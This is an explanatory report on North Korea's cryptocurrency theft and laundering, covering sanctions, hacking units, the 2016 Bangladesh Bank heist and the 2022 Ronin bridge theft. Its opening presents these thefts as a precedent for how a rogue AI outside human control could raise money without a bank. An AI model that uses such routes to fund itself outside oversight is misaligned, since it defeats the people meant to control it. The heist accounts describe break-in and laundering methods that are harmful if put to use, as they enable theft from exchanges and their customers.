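# North Korean cryptocurrency theft as a precedent for fundraising by a sanctioned actor

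## Sanctions on North Korea, its hacking units and the basics of cryptocurrency

North Korea is the largest known thief of cryptocurrency, a kind of digital money that people can hold and send without a bank. It is also a sanctioned actor, meaning a person, body or state that the law forbids banks and firms to deal with. The United Nations and the United States imposed the sanctions because of its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, closing most of the ordinary ways a country earns foreign money. Yet suspected North Korean hackers have taken more than $13 billion from cryptocurrency firms since 2021, according to figures from the analysis company Chainalysis reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). These thefts raise the question of how a state that can hardly open a bank account abroad became so good at obtaining money, and how it manages to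 spend any of it.

Writers on AI risk cite North Korea's cryptocurrency theft because a rogue AI, an AI system acting outside the control of any person or organisation, would also need money and have no lawful way to hold a bank account. North Korea is in roughly that position, and it is well documented that it has raised large sums over the internet.

### What the sanctions forbid

The UN sanctions on North Korea consist of ten Security Council resolutions passed between 2006 and 2017. The last, *Resolution 2397* (2017), was passed 24 days after a missile test. It bars North Korea from exporting food, machinery, electrical equipment, stone, wood or ships; earlier resolutions had already banned exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood. It also limits North Korea's imports to 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 barrels of refined products a year, and bans imports of industrial machinery,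 vehicles and metals, except spare parts for civilian airliners. Governments were required to send home nearly all North Koreans earning an income on their territory by December 2019.

The sanctions also restrict banking. UN resolutions require governments to freeze the funds of listed North Korean bodies. To pay a supplier in dollars, a bank in Pyongyang needs a correspondent, a foreign bank with access to the American payment system that holds an account for it and makes payments from that account. Resolution 2270, from 2016, requires governments to forbid their banks such relationships with North Korean banks, and it gave them 90 days to end existing ones. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, asks every country to apply this ban. In *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team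 urges governments to support that request. The Team consists of eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, and monitors the sanctions now that the UN's own expert panel no longer exists.

The United States also has its own blacklist, kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Americans may not do business with the people and organisations on it, and foreign banks that depend on dollars tend to avoid them too. For example, OFAC's *North Korea Designations* (2016) added a department head in North Korea's foreign spy agency. OFAC added the defence ministry in June 2017 and one of that ministry's software companies in May 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against Over $7.74M Laundered*.

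The sanctions make foreign currency scarce. Sellers abroad do not want North Korean won, so the state has to pay for oil or machine parts in dollars, euros or yuan. It can get these only by exporting goods, sending workers abroad or borrowing, and the sanctions obstruct all three, as well as the bank transfers that would bring the money home.

Sanctions only partly prevent North Korea from earning and moving money abroad. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) repeats a UN estimate that more than 100,000 North Koreans still work abroad, mostly in Russia and China, years after the deadline for sending them home. The Monitoring Team found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money. The state can therefore still reach the banking system through other people's accounts, but this costs money and carries some risk of losing the funds. Cryptocurrency let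 it collect large sums before having to deal with a bank. According to the Monitoring Team, North Korea turned to stealing cryptocurrency around 2017, when sanctions were tightening and the industry was growing fast with little regulation and weak security.

### The spy agency and the names of its hackers

Most of the hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, which reports directly to the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. The government created it in 2009 by merging the army's reconnaissance bureau with two of the ruling party's espionage departments, according to Collins's *The Reconnaissance General Bureau* (2026). The Bureau may now have a new name, though most writers still use the old one. In September 2025 a senior party official referred to a "General Reconnaissance Information Bureau", and South Korea's unification ministry presumed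 that this was the same agency with a larger role in analysing intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025). Daily NK, an outlet with informants inside the country, described a single agency that combines satellite, cyber, signals and human intelligence.

The names of the hacking groups are another matter, because outsiders made them up. Security companies and governments look for intrusions that share code, targets and methods, treat them as the work of one group and give the group a label. Each company has its own scheme, so the same people can have four or five names. Matching a label to an actual office in Pyongyang is a separate and harder job. The Monitoring Team offers the most detailed recent attempt, and it places the main thieves in the 110 Research Institute, which belongs to the Bureau's Third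 Bureau (the department for technical reconnaissance) and probably has the most cyber staff of any unit there. Three labels recur in the cases:

- Lazarus Group is a loose public label for North Korean state hackers in general. The Monitoring Team complains that people use it imprecisely and limits it to four groups inside the 110 Research Institute.
- APT38, also called Bluenoroff, was the label for a team that the Bureau formed in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency, after other units had succeeded in robbing banks. ("APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a skilled and patient hacking group.) Analysts now think that the label covered two groups, TraderTraitor and CryptoCore.
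- TraderTraitor is the FBI's name for the group that it blames for the largest thefts, including those from the exchanges Bybit and Binance.

TraderTraitor stole most of the cryptocurrency that North Korea took in 2024. The Monitoring Team lists 31 thefts that year, worth $1.19 billion in total, and TraderTraitor's ten account for about $1.0 billion of that. Other parts of the Bureau mostly do other kinds of hacking. The 63 Research Center runs Kimsuky, which spies on South Korean and American officials, journalists and researchers. Office 970 runs Andariel, which steals weapons technology and has extorted money from American hospitals by locking their computers.

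Much of this map rests on information from an unnamed member government, which outsiders cannot check. The members are also all adversaries of North Korea, which denies any part in cybercrime. Published accounts disagree as well. Collins, drawing on a 2020 US Army manual, places Lazarus, Bluenoroff and Andariel side by side under a "121st Bureau", with Lazarus responsible for disruption and Bluenoroff for theft. The Monitoring Team's version is newer and follows the thefts more closely. *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, rates it among the most comprehensive overviews available. The Monitoring Team's version is probably the better guide, though its exact placement of the units could easily be wrong.

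### How many hackers, and where they come from

North Korea publishes no figures on its cyber personnel, so the usual estimates come from South Korea. The South Korean defence ministry put the number at 3,000 in 2013 and 6,000 in January 2015, according to Arthur's *North Korea doubles cyber effort* (2015). In October 2024 South Korea's Cyber Operations Command told parliament that the North had about 8,400, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea* (2024). These totals include people who spy on South Korea's armed forces and arms industry. Nobody has published a credible count of those who steal cryptocurrency, but there must be considerably fewer of them.

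The state starts recruiting hackers in school. According to Collins, it picks the best computer students from across the country each year and sends them to two selective middle schools in Pyongyang, where they learn to hack, and then to universities such as Kim Il-sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology. The teaching is good enough that a Kim Chaek team came eighth in the 2019 world final of the main student programming contest, one place behind Seoul National University and thirteen ahead of Harvard. A few colleges train students almost directly for the Bureau. Moranbong College takes about 30 students a year for a five-year course, with two years of military subjects followed by three of programming, interception, codebreaking and hacking. Mirim College graduates about 100 hackers a year, and the Bureau takes 10 to 20 of them.

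These numbers are too low to account for the headcounts, since at 50 recruits a year the Bureau would need more than a century to assemble 6,000 people. Either the ordinary universities supply most of the staff, or the totals include many people who are not elite hackers, or the college figures are out of date. The last is quite possible, because several of the figures in Collins come from sources dated 2013 to 2020.

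Some hackers work abroad, where internet connections are better. According to Collins, teams have operated in the Chinese cities of Shenyang, Dalian, Guangzhou and Beijing using trading companies as cover, with a hotel in Shenyang as one known base.

### The ministries that hire out programmers

Besides stealing cryptocurrency, North Korea earns money online through information technology (IT) workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. Several ministries and party offices, not only the spy agency, run their own teams, each behind a company that looks like an ordinary software business. The Monitoring Team traces the company Chinyong to the defence ministry and Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation to the ministry that manages the nuclear weapons programme. Another company works for Office 39, which handles money for the leadership. The Munitions Industry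 Department, which oversees missile development, has the most such companies. The political police also have teams; the ruling party recently renamed that ministry the State Information Bureau, Daily NK reported. Each parent body spends at least part of its programmers' earnings on its own activities, such as weapons work or buying consumer goods, so a ministry that wants a bigger budget has a reason to hire more programmers.

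North Korea's programmers and hackers overlap. One office of the spy agency does both freelance programming and hacking, and the Monitoring Team blames IT workers for nine of the thefts in its 2024 list. Those nine thefts totaled about $23 million, roughly 2% of what TraderTraitor took that year.

IT workers are civilians. Daily NK reported that they apply for overseas posts through recruitment drives held by the big state agencies. The Monitoring Team estimated that, as of early 2025, 1,000 to 1,500 of them were in China, 150 to 300 in Russia, 20 to 40 in Laos and a handful each in Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Nigeria and Tanzania, with an unknown number in Cambodia. Another 450 to 1,200 worked from North Korea. Russian companies had contracts to take in a few hundred more.

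Other counts are higher. The UN's expert panel estimated in 2023 that there were between 3,000 and 10,000 IT workers overseas, and Tom's Hardware has written of 100,000 who earn about $500 million a year. The 100,000 figure looks like a mix-up with the estimate for North Korean labourers of every kind, because it would mean $5,000 per programmer per year, and managers demand more than that in a month. The Monitoring Team calls its own count conservative, and its earnings estimates suggest that it is. Even 3,200 people earning the $10,000 a month that it gives as the average for overseas workers would bring in only about $384 million a year, near the bottom of the $350 million to $800 million that it thinks IT workers earned in 2024.

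### Earnings quotas

Each team has a manager who must make sure that every worker brings in a set sum each month. The Monitoring Team puts this quota at $10,000 or more, but it also describes a manager in Russia whose targets ranged from $3,500 to $100,000 per person, so the minimum evidently varies. North Korean construction workers in Russia earn around $800 a month before deductions, according to Al Jazeera's *North Korea’s Forced Labour Reaches Europe* (2026). A programmer who meets the $10,000 quota therefore brings in about as much as a dozen construction workers, and can do so without leaving Pyongyang.

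IT workers keep very little of the money they earn. Half typically goes to the agency that runs the team, and the government, superiors and foreign helpers take further shares. The Monitoring Team says that some workers keep as little as 5 to 10%. Fortune (2025) reports that workers keep under 20% on average and must pay for their own equipment out of that. It cites one worker who earned $5,000 in a month and kept $200, and reports that North Korea doubled the quota for workers in China in 2025. Former workers in Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers forced into brutal workloads, surveilled 24/7* describe round-the-clock monitoring and say that only those who meet the quota are paid. The system costs the state little to run and gives workers strong reasons to take any job that pays.

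### How cryptocurrency works

A cryptocurrency records every payment in a public ledger, usually called a blockchain. Many computers around the world store identical copies of the ledger, and anyone can read it. With ordinary money, banks keep the accounts and customers see only their own. Bitcoin and Ethereum have separate ledgers. Each entry shows the amount, the time and the addresses involved, but no names. An address is a long string of characters that works like an account number.

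To spend from an address, a person needs only its private key, the secret number that authorises payments. The network accepts a payment from a thief who has the key just as it would from the owner, and on the major ledgers no bank can refuse or reverse it. This is why cryptocurrency suits a sanctioned actor so well. It also means that every large theft involves obtaining keys or tricking the people who hold them.

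Most people let an exchange, a company where customers buy, sell and store coins, hold their keys. A large exchange may therefore control billions of dollars with a few keys. It keeps the coins it needs for daily withdrawals in a hot wallet, whose keys are online, and the bulk in a cold wallet, whose keys are offline except when it moves funds. Many firms add a multisignature wallet, which releases funds only when a set number of key holders approve. The Indian exchange WazirX required three approvals from its own staff and a fourth from an outside security company, but TraderTraitor still stole about $230 million from the exchange in July 2024. According to the Monitoring Team, security researchers suspect that the signers saw an ordinary transfer on their screens while approving something else. Requiring extra signatures protects against a stolen key, but much less against false information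 shown to every signer.

A stablecoin is a token pegged to a currency, usually the dollar, and its issuer can often freeze it. The Department of Justice alleges that North Korean IT workers are often paid in the two best-known stablecoins, USDT and USDC. Thieves hold stablecoins only briefly and prefer bitcoin, which has no issuer that could freeze it. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, and a mixer pools many users' coins to hide which deposit funded which withdrawal. An over-the-counter (OTC) trader swaps cryptocurrency for cash or bank money privately, outside an exchange. North Korea relies on OTC traders, mostly in China, because few sellers of fuel or machine parts accept cryptocurrency.

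### Following $100 on the ledger

Suppose Ana wants to send Ben $100 in USDT. She opens an account at an exchange, shows her passport and deposits $100 from her bank. The exchange credits her with 100 USDT in its own books, but nothing appears on the public ledger yet. When she withdraws the coins to her own address, anyone can see 100 USDT move from an address that analysts know is the exchange's to a new one. When she pays Ben, a second entry shows the coins going from her address to his.

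An observer can read both entries for as long as the ledger exists, and can tell that Ben's coins came from the exchange through one other address. The entries don't show who Ana and Ben are or what the payment was for, but the exchange has a copy of Ana's passport, and the police can ask for it. Investigators nearly always get names this way, from a company that handles cryptocurrency and knows who its customers are.

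Ben now uses a bridge. He sends his 100 USDT to the bridge's address on the original ledger, and a moment later slightly less than 100 arrives at a new address on a different ledger. If the bridge publishes no record linking the two entries, an analyst has to match them by amount and time, which is easy when there are few payments and harder when there are thousands of similar ones. Finally, Ben sends the coins to an OTC trader, who hands him $97 in cash. The ledger records that another address received the coins, but not the cash or the change of ownership, since Ben would have left the same kind of entry by moving the coins between two of his own addresses.

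After the Binance theft of October 2026, the FBI said TraderTraitor was converting the stolen coins into other cryptocurrencies. But Michael Barnhart, a researcher who has tracked North Korean hackers for years, told Greig that the group sells its coins almost at once to Chinese criminals, and that people following the transfers were "actually just watching Chinese launderers at work". If he is right, North Korea already had its money, and the launderers bore the loss of any coins frozen after the sale.

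## The 2016 Bangladesh Bank theft and the move from banks to cryptocurrency

Before North Korea's hackers concentrated on cryptocurrency, they robbed banks. In February 2016 they tried to steal about $951 million from the central bank of Bangladesh and got away with $81 million. Most of the attempt failed because the transfers had to pass through several institutions, some of which stopped them. Cryptocurrency transfers pass through far fewer institutions that can stop them.

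Banks send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging network run by a consortium of financial institutions. Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, kept its dollar reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and spent from it by sending SWIFT messages. Anyone who could send messages from its SWIFT terminal could therefore order payments from the account.

### A year inside the bank

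The most detailed public account of the break-in is an FBI agent's affidavit in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Park Jin Hyok* (2018). The hackers were researching banks in Bangladesh by October 2014. On 29 January 2015 they sent ten emails to sixteen staff addresses at Bangladesh Bank, posing as a job applicant and linking to what looked like a CV. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the hackers had installed a program that let them return at will and disguised its traffic as ordinary encrypted web browsing.

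The thieves also needed somewhere to send the money. In May 2015, a branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) on Jupiter Street in Manila opened five accounts in dollars, each with $500, for people who did not exist. The accounts then lay unused for almost nine months. These details come from *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2022), a ruling by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court. The judge took the facts mainly from Bangladesh Bank's complaint and assumed they were true when deciding whether the case could go ahead. RCBC denies taking part in any conspiracy.

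On 29 January 2016 the hackers reached the computer that ran the bank's SWIFT software. At least one of their login attempts used the name of a South American currency exchange they were also targeting. The FBI thinks they had confused their targets, and it used the mistake to link the two operations.

### Thirty-six payment orders

The hackers began sending orders on the evening of Thursday 4 February, when the bank had closed but it was still morning in New York. Of the 36 orders, the New York Fed paid one, for $20 million to Sri Lanka. It rejected the other 35 because they did not name the correspondent banks through which the money would leave the United States.

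The Fed sent messages about the faulty orders to Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT system, which the hackers now controlled. The hackers filled in the missing details on 34 orders and sent them again around midnight. They seem never to have resent the remaining order. This time the Fed paid four of the 34, worth $81 million, to the false accounts in Manila. It blocked the other 30, worth about $850 million according to a Bangladesh Bank document described in Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery*. The usual figure of $951 million therefore includes five payments that went through, worth about $101 million, and the 30 that were blocked.

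Bangladesh Bank's software normally produced a document confirming each SWIFT message and kept a copy in a database. The hackers' malware interfered with both. The hackers also timed the theft well. Bangladesh's weekend falls on Friday and Saturday, New York's falls on Saturday and Sunday, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines.

### Which checks worked

Bangladesh Bank got back the $20 million sent to Sri Lanka because of a spelling mistake. The payee was supposed to be a charitable foundation, but the order read "fundation". According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, and the receiving bank in Sri Lanka both contacted Bangladesh Bank.

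Accounts differ on what stopped the 30 larger orders. Bangladesh Bank's document cites missing details about the payees. Sources in BusinessLIVE's *How New York Fed fumbled over the Bangladesh Bank cyber heist* (2016) say the Fed looked more closely by chance, because the Manila branch's address contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. Banking sources in Lincoln Daily News' *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks* mention a typing error and an unusual number of payments to private parties. These explanations are compatible, since one alert could have led staff to notice the other problems.

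The Fed's own defences against fraud were weak. An official quoted in the same Lincoln Daily News report said the Fed's automated scanners worked well against money laundering and sanctions violations but would not stop fraudulent transfers. The Fed had blocked the four Manila payments hours before approving them, according to Fortune (2016). Adding the missing bank details completed the orders but did not show that Bangladesh Bank had sent them.

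The checks in Manila failed almost completely, if Bangladesh Bank's account is accurate. RCBC had opened the accounts on fake driving licences, and four of its five welcome letters had come back as undeliverable. It put a hold on the accounts on Friday evening, but a senior manager had the hold lifted after 45 minutes. On Monday, Bangladesh Bank sent requests to stop payment. Someone had signed RCBC out of SWIFT the day before, so the requests arrived only at 9:11 on Tuesday morning. According to the complaint, as recounted in New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2023), the branch then moved about $58 million out of the accounts before noon. When RCBC restored the hold that afternoon, $68,335.63 was left.

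A money-transfer company called Philrem changed most of the dollars into pesos. It sent about $29 million to the Solaire casino, which issued chips to twenty gamblers, and roughly $21 million to the company behind another casino, the Midas. It delivered another $30.6 million in cash. Philippine law at the time exempted casinos from reporting suspicious transactions, and gamblers could swap their chips for clean cash at the end of each night. Gambling at the Solaire continued until 10 March, more than a week after the Philippine press reported where the money was. The casino then confiscated chips and cash worth a little over $2 million.

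The FBI's case for North Korean responsibility rests on overlaps with other attacks. The hackers used some of the same email accounts against Sony Pictures in 2014, and some of these accounts were linked to North Korean internet addresses. One password in the malware was nearly identical to a long password from another North Korean intrusion. The US charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer for a North Korean front company. The Treasury blacklisted Park and the company the day the charges became public, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The US later charged two more men, but no court has tested the evidence at a trial.

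### Ten years of trying to get the money back

Apart from the Sri Lankan payment, Bangladesh has got back about $15 million, which the Philippine government recovered from a casino owner. The other $66.4 million was still missing in November 2026, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026). The public court papers trace the money as far as the casinos and the cash deliveries, and how much reached Pyongyang is unknown.

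Bangladesh Bank has mostly pursued RCBC, which, unlike the hackers, has assets that a court can reach. The bank first sued in an American federal court in 2019. Philippine Daily Inquirer's *US court dismisses Bangladesh suit vs RCBC* reported that the court dismissed the case in March 2020 because the bank had not made out a claim under federal racketeering law. The bank sued again two months later in the New York state courts. In January 2023 the judge let the claims against RCBC proceed, reasoning that the theft had begun with the opening of the false accounts rather than with the hack. In February 2024 an appeal court dismissed three of the claims and four of the individual defendants but let the rest of the case continue, according to The Financial Express. InsiderPH's *RCBC appeal denied* reported that RCBC also failed to have the case moved out of New York. RCBC had meanwhile sued Bangladesh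 Bank for defamation in the Philippines, but a court there dismissed the complaint in August 2022 for lack of jurisdiction, according to Daily Tribune's *Near perfect heist* (2022).

In Bangladesh, a Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC on 18 September 2025, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025). The police had requested the order, citing evidence and witness statements from the Philippine government, the Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported. But a Bangladeshi court has no direct power over a bank in Manila, and RCBC would have to pay from its own funds because the stolen money left the bank in 2016.

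The criminal case in Dhaka, open since March 2016, has made little progress. In June 2026 দৈনিক নয়া দিগন্ত's *আতিউরসহ অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন* described a draft charge sheet with 64 accused, including the central bank's governor at the time of the theft. On 25 November the police missed the deadline to submit their report for the hundredth time, and the court gave them until 30 December.

### What cryptocurrency offered the thieves

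The Bangladesh Bank thieves needed the New York Fed, American correspondent banks, a branch in Manila, a money-transfer company and two casinos to move the money. Any of them could have stopped it, and a few did. A thief who has an exchange's private keys needs none of them because he can send the coins directly to his own address. Nobody can reverse the transfer, so Bangladesh Bank's stop requests could not have stopped a bitcoin payment even if someone had read them immediately.

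Cryptocurrency networks also run day and night. In 2016 the hackers had to time their orders to the Fed's working hours while avoiding those of Bangladesh Bank. With cryptocurrency they can transfer the stolen funds whenever the victim's staff are asleep, and the network will still process the transaction.

Cryptocurrency firms were also easier to break into. Many were only a few years old and held far more money than most companies their size. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jon Chang Hyok* (2020), an indictment of Park and two other North Koreans, the hackers emailed malware to an employee of a Slovenian cryptocurrency company on 4 December 2017 and took about $75 million less than two weeks later. The Bangladesh theft had taken a year from the first email. Some cryptocurrency thefts also took longer than the Slovenian one, and an Indonesian exchange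 lost $24.9 million about six months after the first emails to its staff.

Stolen coins, however, are harder to spend than pesos from a casino. The move to cryptocurrency mainly delayed the laundering until the money was out of the victim's reach.

### The turn in 2017

The first targets were in South Korea. In April 2017 thieves took bitcoin worth about $5 million from Yapizon, a small exchange there. It renamed itself Youbit, lost 17% of its assets in a second theft that December and filed for bankruptcy. North Korea was suspected, but the American indictment includes neither theft. The one South Korean case it includes is an extortion attempt, in which the hackers stole customer data from an exchange, demanded about $16 million in cryptocurrency and published the data in June 2017 when the exchange refused. The move to cryptocurrency first became visible in South Korea, but the Slovenian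 theft is better evidence of how much money the hackers could make from it.

They did not give up on banks. The table lists the main thefts in the indictment, with the amounts that left the victims' accounts.

| Date | Victim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Bangladesh Bank | $101 million |
| July 2016 | A bank in Africa | $104.1 million |
| October 2017 | Far Eastern International Bank, Taiwan | $60.1 million |
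| December 2017 | Slovenian cryptocurrency company | $75 million |
| January 2018 | Bancomext, Mexico | $110 million |
| September 2018 | Indonesian cryptocurrency exchange | $24.9 million |
| October 2018 | BankIslami, Pakistan (cash machines) | $6.1 million |
| February 2019 | A bank in Malta | $6.4 million and €7.1 million |
| August 2020 | New York financial firm (cryptocurrency) | $11.8 million |

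The bank thefts in the indictment add up to nearly $400 million and the cryptocurrency thefts to about $112 million. These totals exaggerate how much more the thieves made from banks, because victims could sometimes get bank transfers reversed and the indictment leaves out many cryptocurrency thefts. The hackers evidently carried out both kinds of theft from December 2017 to February 2019. In 2017 they were also extorting money from online casinos, so they seem to have been trying several ways to make money at once.

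### Sanctions or easy targets?

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team mentions both tightening sanctions and weak security when it describes North Korea's turn to cryptocurrency. The timing doesn't show how much each contributed, because the UN banned most of North Korea's main exports in 2017, the same year the price of bitcoin rose more than tenfold.

Sanctions are a good explanation for why North Korea steals, but a weaker one for why it switched to cryptocurrency. A state short of dollars has a reason to rob anyone who has them. The hackers were already planning bank thefts in 2014, and the UN ban on correspondent accounts for North Korean banks came a month after the Bangladesh theft. The ban also did not stop them from moving stolen money through other people's accounts, which they went on doing in Taiwan, Cambodia and South Korea. Thieves under no sanctions were robbing exchanges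 too. In August 2016, a hacker with no government behind him took about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex.

The best evidence that sanctions helped motivate the move to cryptocurrency is Marine Chain, a failed scheme to sell investors digital tokens representing shares in cargo ships. Kim Il, one of the three indicted men, worked on it from late 2017, and the indictment alleges that one purpose was to evade American sanctions. At least some people in the spy agency therefore saw cryptocurrency as a way around sanctions, not only as something easy to steal. Sanctions also make coins more useful to North Korea than to an ordinary thief, because North Korea can hold them for months without needing a bank.

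North Korea probably switched from banks to cryptocurrency mainly because exchanges were easier targets. Without sanctions it would have had less need to steal, but hackers choosing between a central bank and a young exchange in 2017 would still have had good reason to pick the exchange.

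## The 2022 Ronin theft and the major heists of 2017 to 2024

The largest theft blamed on North Korea before 2025 was from the Ronin bridge, which served players of the video game Axie Infinity. On 23 March 2022, hackers took 173,600 ether, the currency of the Ethereum ledger, and 25.5 million USDC.

Axie Infinity is a game in which players buy and trade digital creatures, and some workers in Southeast Asia once made a living from it. At its peak in November 2021 it had 2.7 million daily users, according to The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world’s most popular crypto* (2022). The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran it on its own ledger, Ronin, which a bridge connected to Ethereum.

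### What the validators did

A player who wanted to use one ether in the game sent it to the bridge's address on Ethereum, where it stayed. Ronin then credited the player with a token representing one ether. To withdraw the ether, the player gave up the token, and the bridge released one ether from its pool. The pool therefore held all the money that players had deposited and not yet withdrawn.

Ethereum and Ronin cannot read each other's ledgers, so the bridge between them relied on nine validators to confirm that a player had deposited money or given up a token. Each validator was a computer with a private key, which it used to sign the deposits and withdrawals it accepted. The bridge acted once five validators had signed. It checked only the signatures, so anyone with five of the keys could withdraw ether that did not belong to them.

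### A job offer and a forgotten permission

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the theft told The Block how the hackers reached those validators. Recruiters for a fake company approached Sky Mavis staff, through LinkedIn according to one of the sources. A senior engineer went through several rounds of interviews and received a very generous job offer as a PDF. When the engineer downloaded it, spyware entered the company's systems.

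Sky Mavis declined to comment on that story. Its own account, Ronin's *Back to Building*, confirms only that the hackers compromised one employee, who has since left, and used that person's access to reach the validators. The fake-job account is plausible because the FBI later described a similar approach in another theft, but it relies on two anonymous sources.

The hackers had four keys but needed five. The fifth validator belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's supporters that was supposed to be independent of Sky Mavis. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more traffic than it could handle and asked the DAO for help, and the DAO let it sign certain transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Three months later the hackers, already inside Sky Mavis, used one of its servers to obtain the DAO's signature. They then forged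 two withdrawals and emptied the pool.

### Six days without an alarm

Sky Mavis discovered the theft on 29 March, when a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Evidently nobody there was checking Ethereum's public ledger, where both payments had been visible for six days.

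The bridge's design also hid the loss. The hackers took the ether on Ethereum and left the tokens on Ronin alone, so players' in-game balances looked the same. Nothing backed those tokens anymore, but a player would find out only by trying to cash out.

The delay between the theft and its discovery partly explains why published values differ. The Block put the loss at $540 million, while the FBI put it at $620 million in a statement reported by UPI (2022). These totals imply prices of about $2,960 and $3,420 per ether, and the price rose by roughly that difference during the delay.

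The FBI blamed "Lazarus Group and APT38" on 14 April, 16 days after the discovery, and the Treasury added the address that had received the coins to its sanctions list. Sky Mavis raised $150 million from investors led by Binance, and used that money and its own funds to repay users. The bridge reopened on 28 June.

### Five signatures from one break-in

Who controlled the validators' keys mattered more than how many validators there were. If Sky Mavis had run 11 validators out of 21, a single break-in would still have been enough. Sky Mavis, however, called the small number of validators the root cause. White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, similarly compared Ronin's nine validators with the thousands of computers that confirmed transactions on Ethereum.

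Suppose that hackers have a 10% chance of breaking into any one organisation. If nine unconnected organisations each held one of the bridge's keys, the chance of getting at least five keys would be about 1 in 1,100. With five signatures available from inside one company, it was 1 in 10. Real organisations are never fully independent, because the same fake recruiter can write to all of them, so spreading the keys would help less than this calculation suggests, though the benefit would still be large.

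Sky Mavis required only five signatures because some validators kept falling behind the ledger, and a threshold of five let the bridge keep working with four of them out of action. After the theft, the company raised the threshold to eight, which meant the bridge could keep working with only one validator out of action. It also began adding validators, with a long-term goal of more than 100.

The redesigned Ronin bridge required a person's involvement to pay out sums as large as the stolen ones. This brought back the kind of check that had saved most of Bangladesh Bank's money in 2016.

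### The main thefts from 2018 to 2024

The table covers the best-known thefts after those of 2017. Analysis companies often name a suspect long before any government does. After the theft from Horizon, a bridge owned by the blockchain company Harmony, the analysis company Elliptic pointed to Lazarus within days, but the FBI did not do so until January 2023, according to SecurityWeek.

| Date | Victim | Type of target | Value at the time | Point of failure | Who attributed it to North Korea |
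|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Coincheck, Japan | Exchange | About $530 million | Coins in a hot wallet without multisignature protection | **Contested.** South Korean intelligence suspected North Korea; Japanese press reports pointed to Russian hackers |
| September 2020 | KuCoin, Singapore | Exchange | About $280 million | Stolen keys to hot wallets | Chainalysis; apparently also a UN member state |
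| March 2022 | Ronin | Bridge | $540–620 million | Five of nine validator keys | FBI |
| June 2022 | Harmony's Horizon | Bridge | $100 million | Stolen private keys | Elliptic, then the FBI |
| June 2023 | Atomic Wallet | Wallet app for individuals | $100–120 million | Not established | FBI |
| September 2023 | Stake.com | Betting site | $41 million | Hot wallets; how the thieves got in is unclear | FBI |
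| May 2024 | DMM Bitcoin, Japan | Exchange | $308 million | Altered transaction request | FBI, US Defense Department and Japanese police |
| July 2024 | WazirX, India | Exchange | $235 million | Signers apparently approved a disguised transfer | US and South Korea; **complicated** by an arrest in India |
| October 2024 | Radiant Capital | Decentralised lending service | $50 million | Not given in the governments' statement | US and South Korea |

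North Korea's role is most doubtful in the Coincheck theft. South Korea's intelligence agency told parliament soon afterwards that it suspected North Korea, according to Verdict, but the agency published no proof. FXStreet's *Russian hackers linked to Coincheck’s 2018 $530 million hack attack* (2019) recounts Japanese media reports from June 2019 that investigators had found two viruses, Mokes and Netwire, on employees' computers. A Russian group had once offered one of the viruses to other criminals, according to SiliconANGLE's *Russians blamed for $530M hack of Japanese cryptocurrency exchange Coincheck* (2019).

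Neither side's evidence is strong. Criminals can get malware from each other, so it is weak evidence of who used it. But the American indictment of 2020 does not list Coincheck among North Korea's thefts. The analysis company TRM Labs apparently doesn't count it either, since the list of the five biggest thefts in its *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* includes the much smaller DMM theft. Leaving Coincheck out of North Korea's total is safer.

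The case against North Korea over KuCoin is stronger, though partly circumstantial. *Chainalysis Finds North Korean Hackers' Role in $281M KuCoin Attack* (Shome, 2021) reports that Chainalysis matched the thieves' laundering methods to those used in earlier North Korean thefts. According to NK News' *North Korean hackers stole $316 million in less than two years*, a UN report blamed North Korea for a theft of the same size in the same month, but it relied on a single member state and did not name the exchange.

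Indian police arrested a man from West Bengal in November 2024 and accused him of being behind the WazirX theft, according to The Record. Two months later the US and South Korea, citing detailed industry analysis, blamed North Korea in the *Joint Statement on Cryptocurrency Thefts by the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. Japan signed the statement but joined only in its attributions of other thefts, including DMM's. Both accusations could be true, because North Korean hackers do use local helpers, but the US and South Korea did not mention the arrest.

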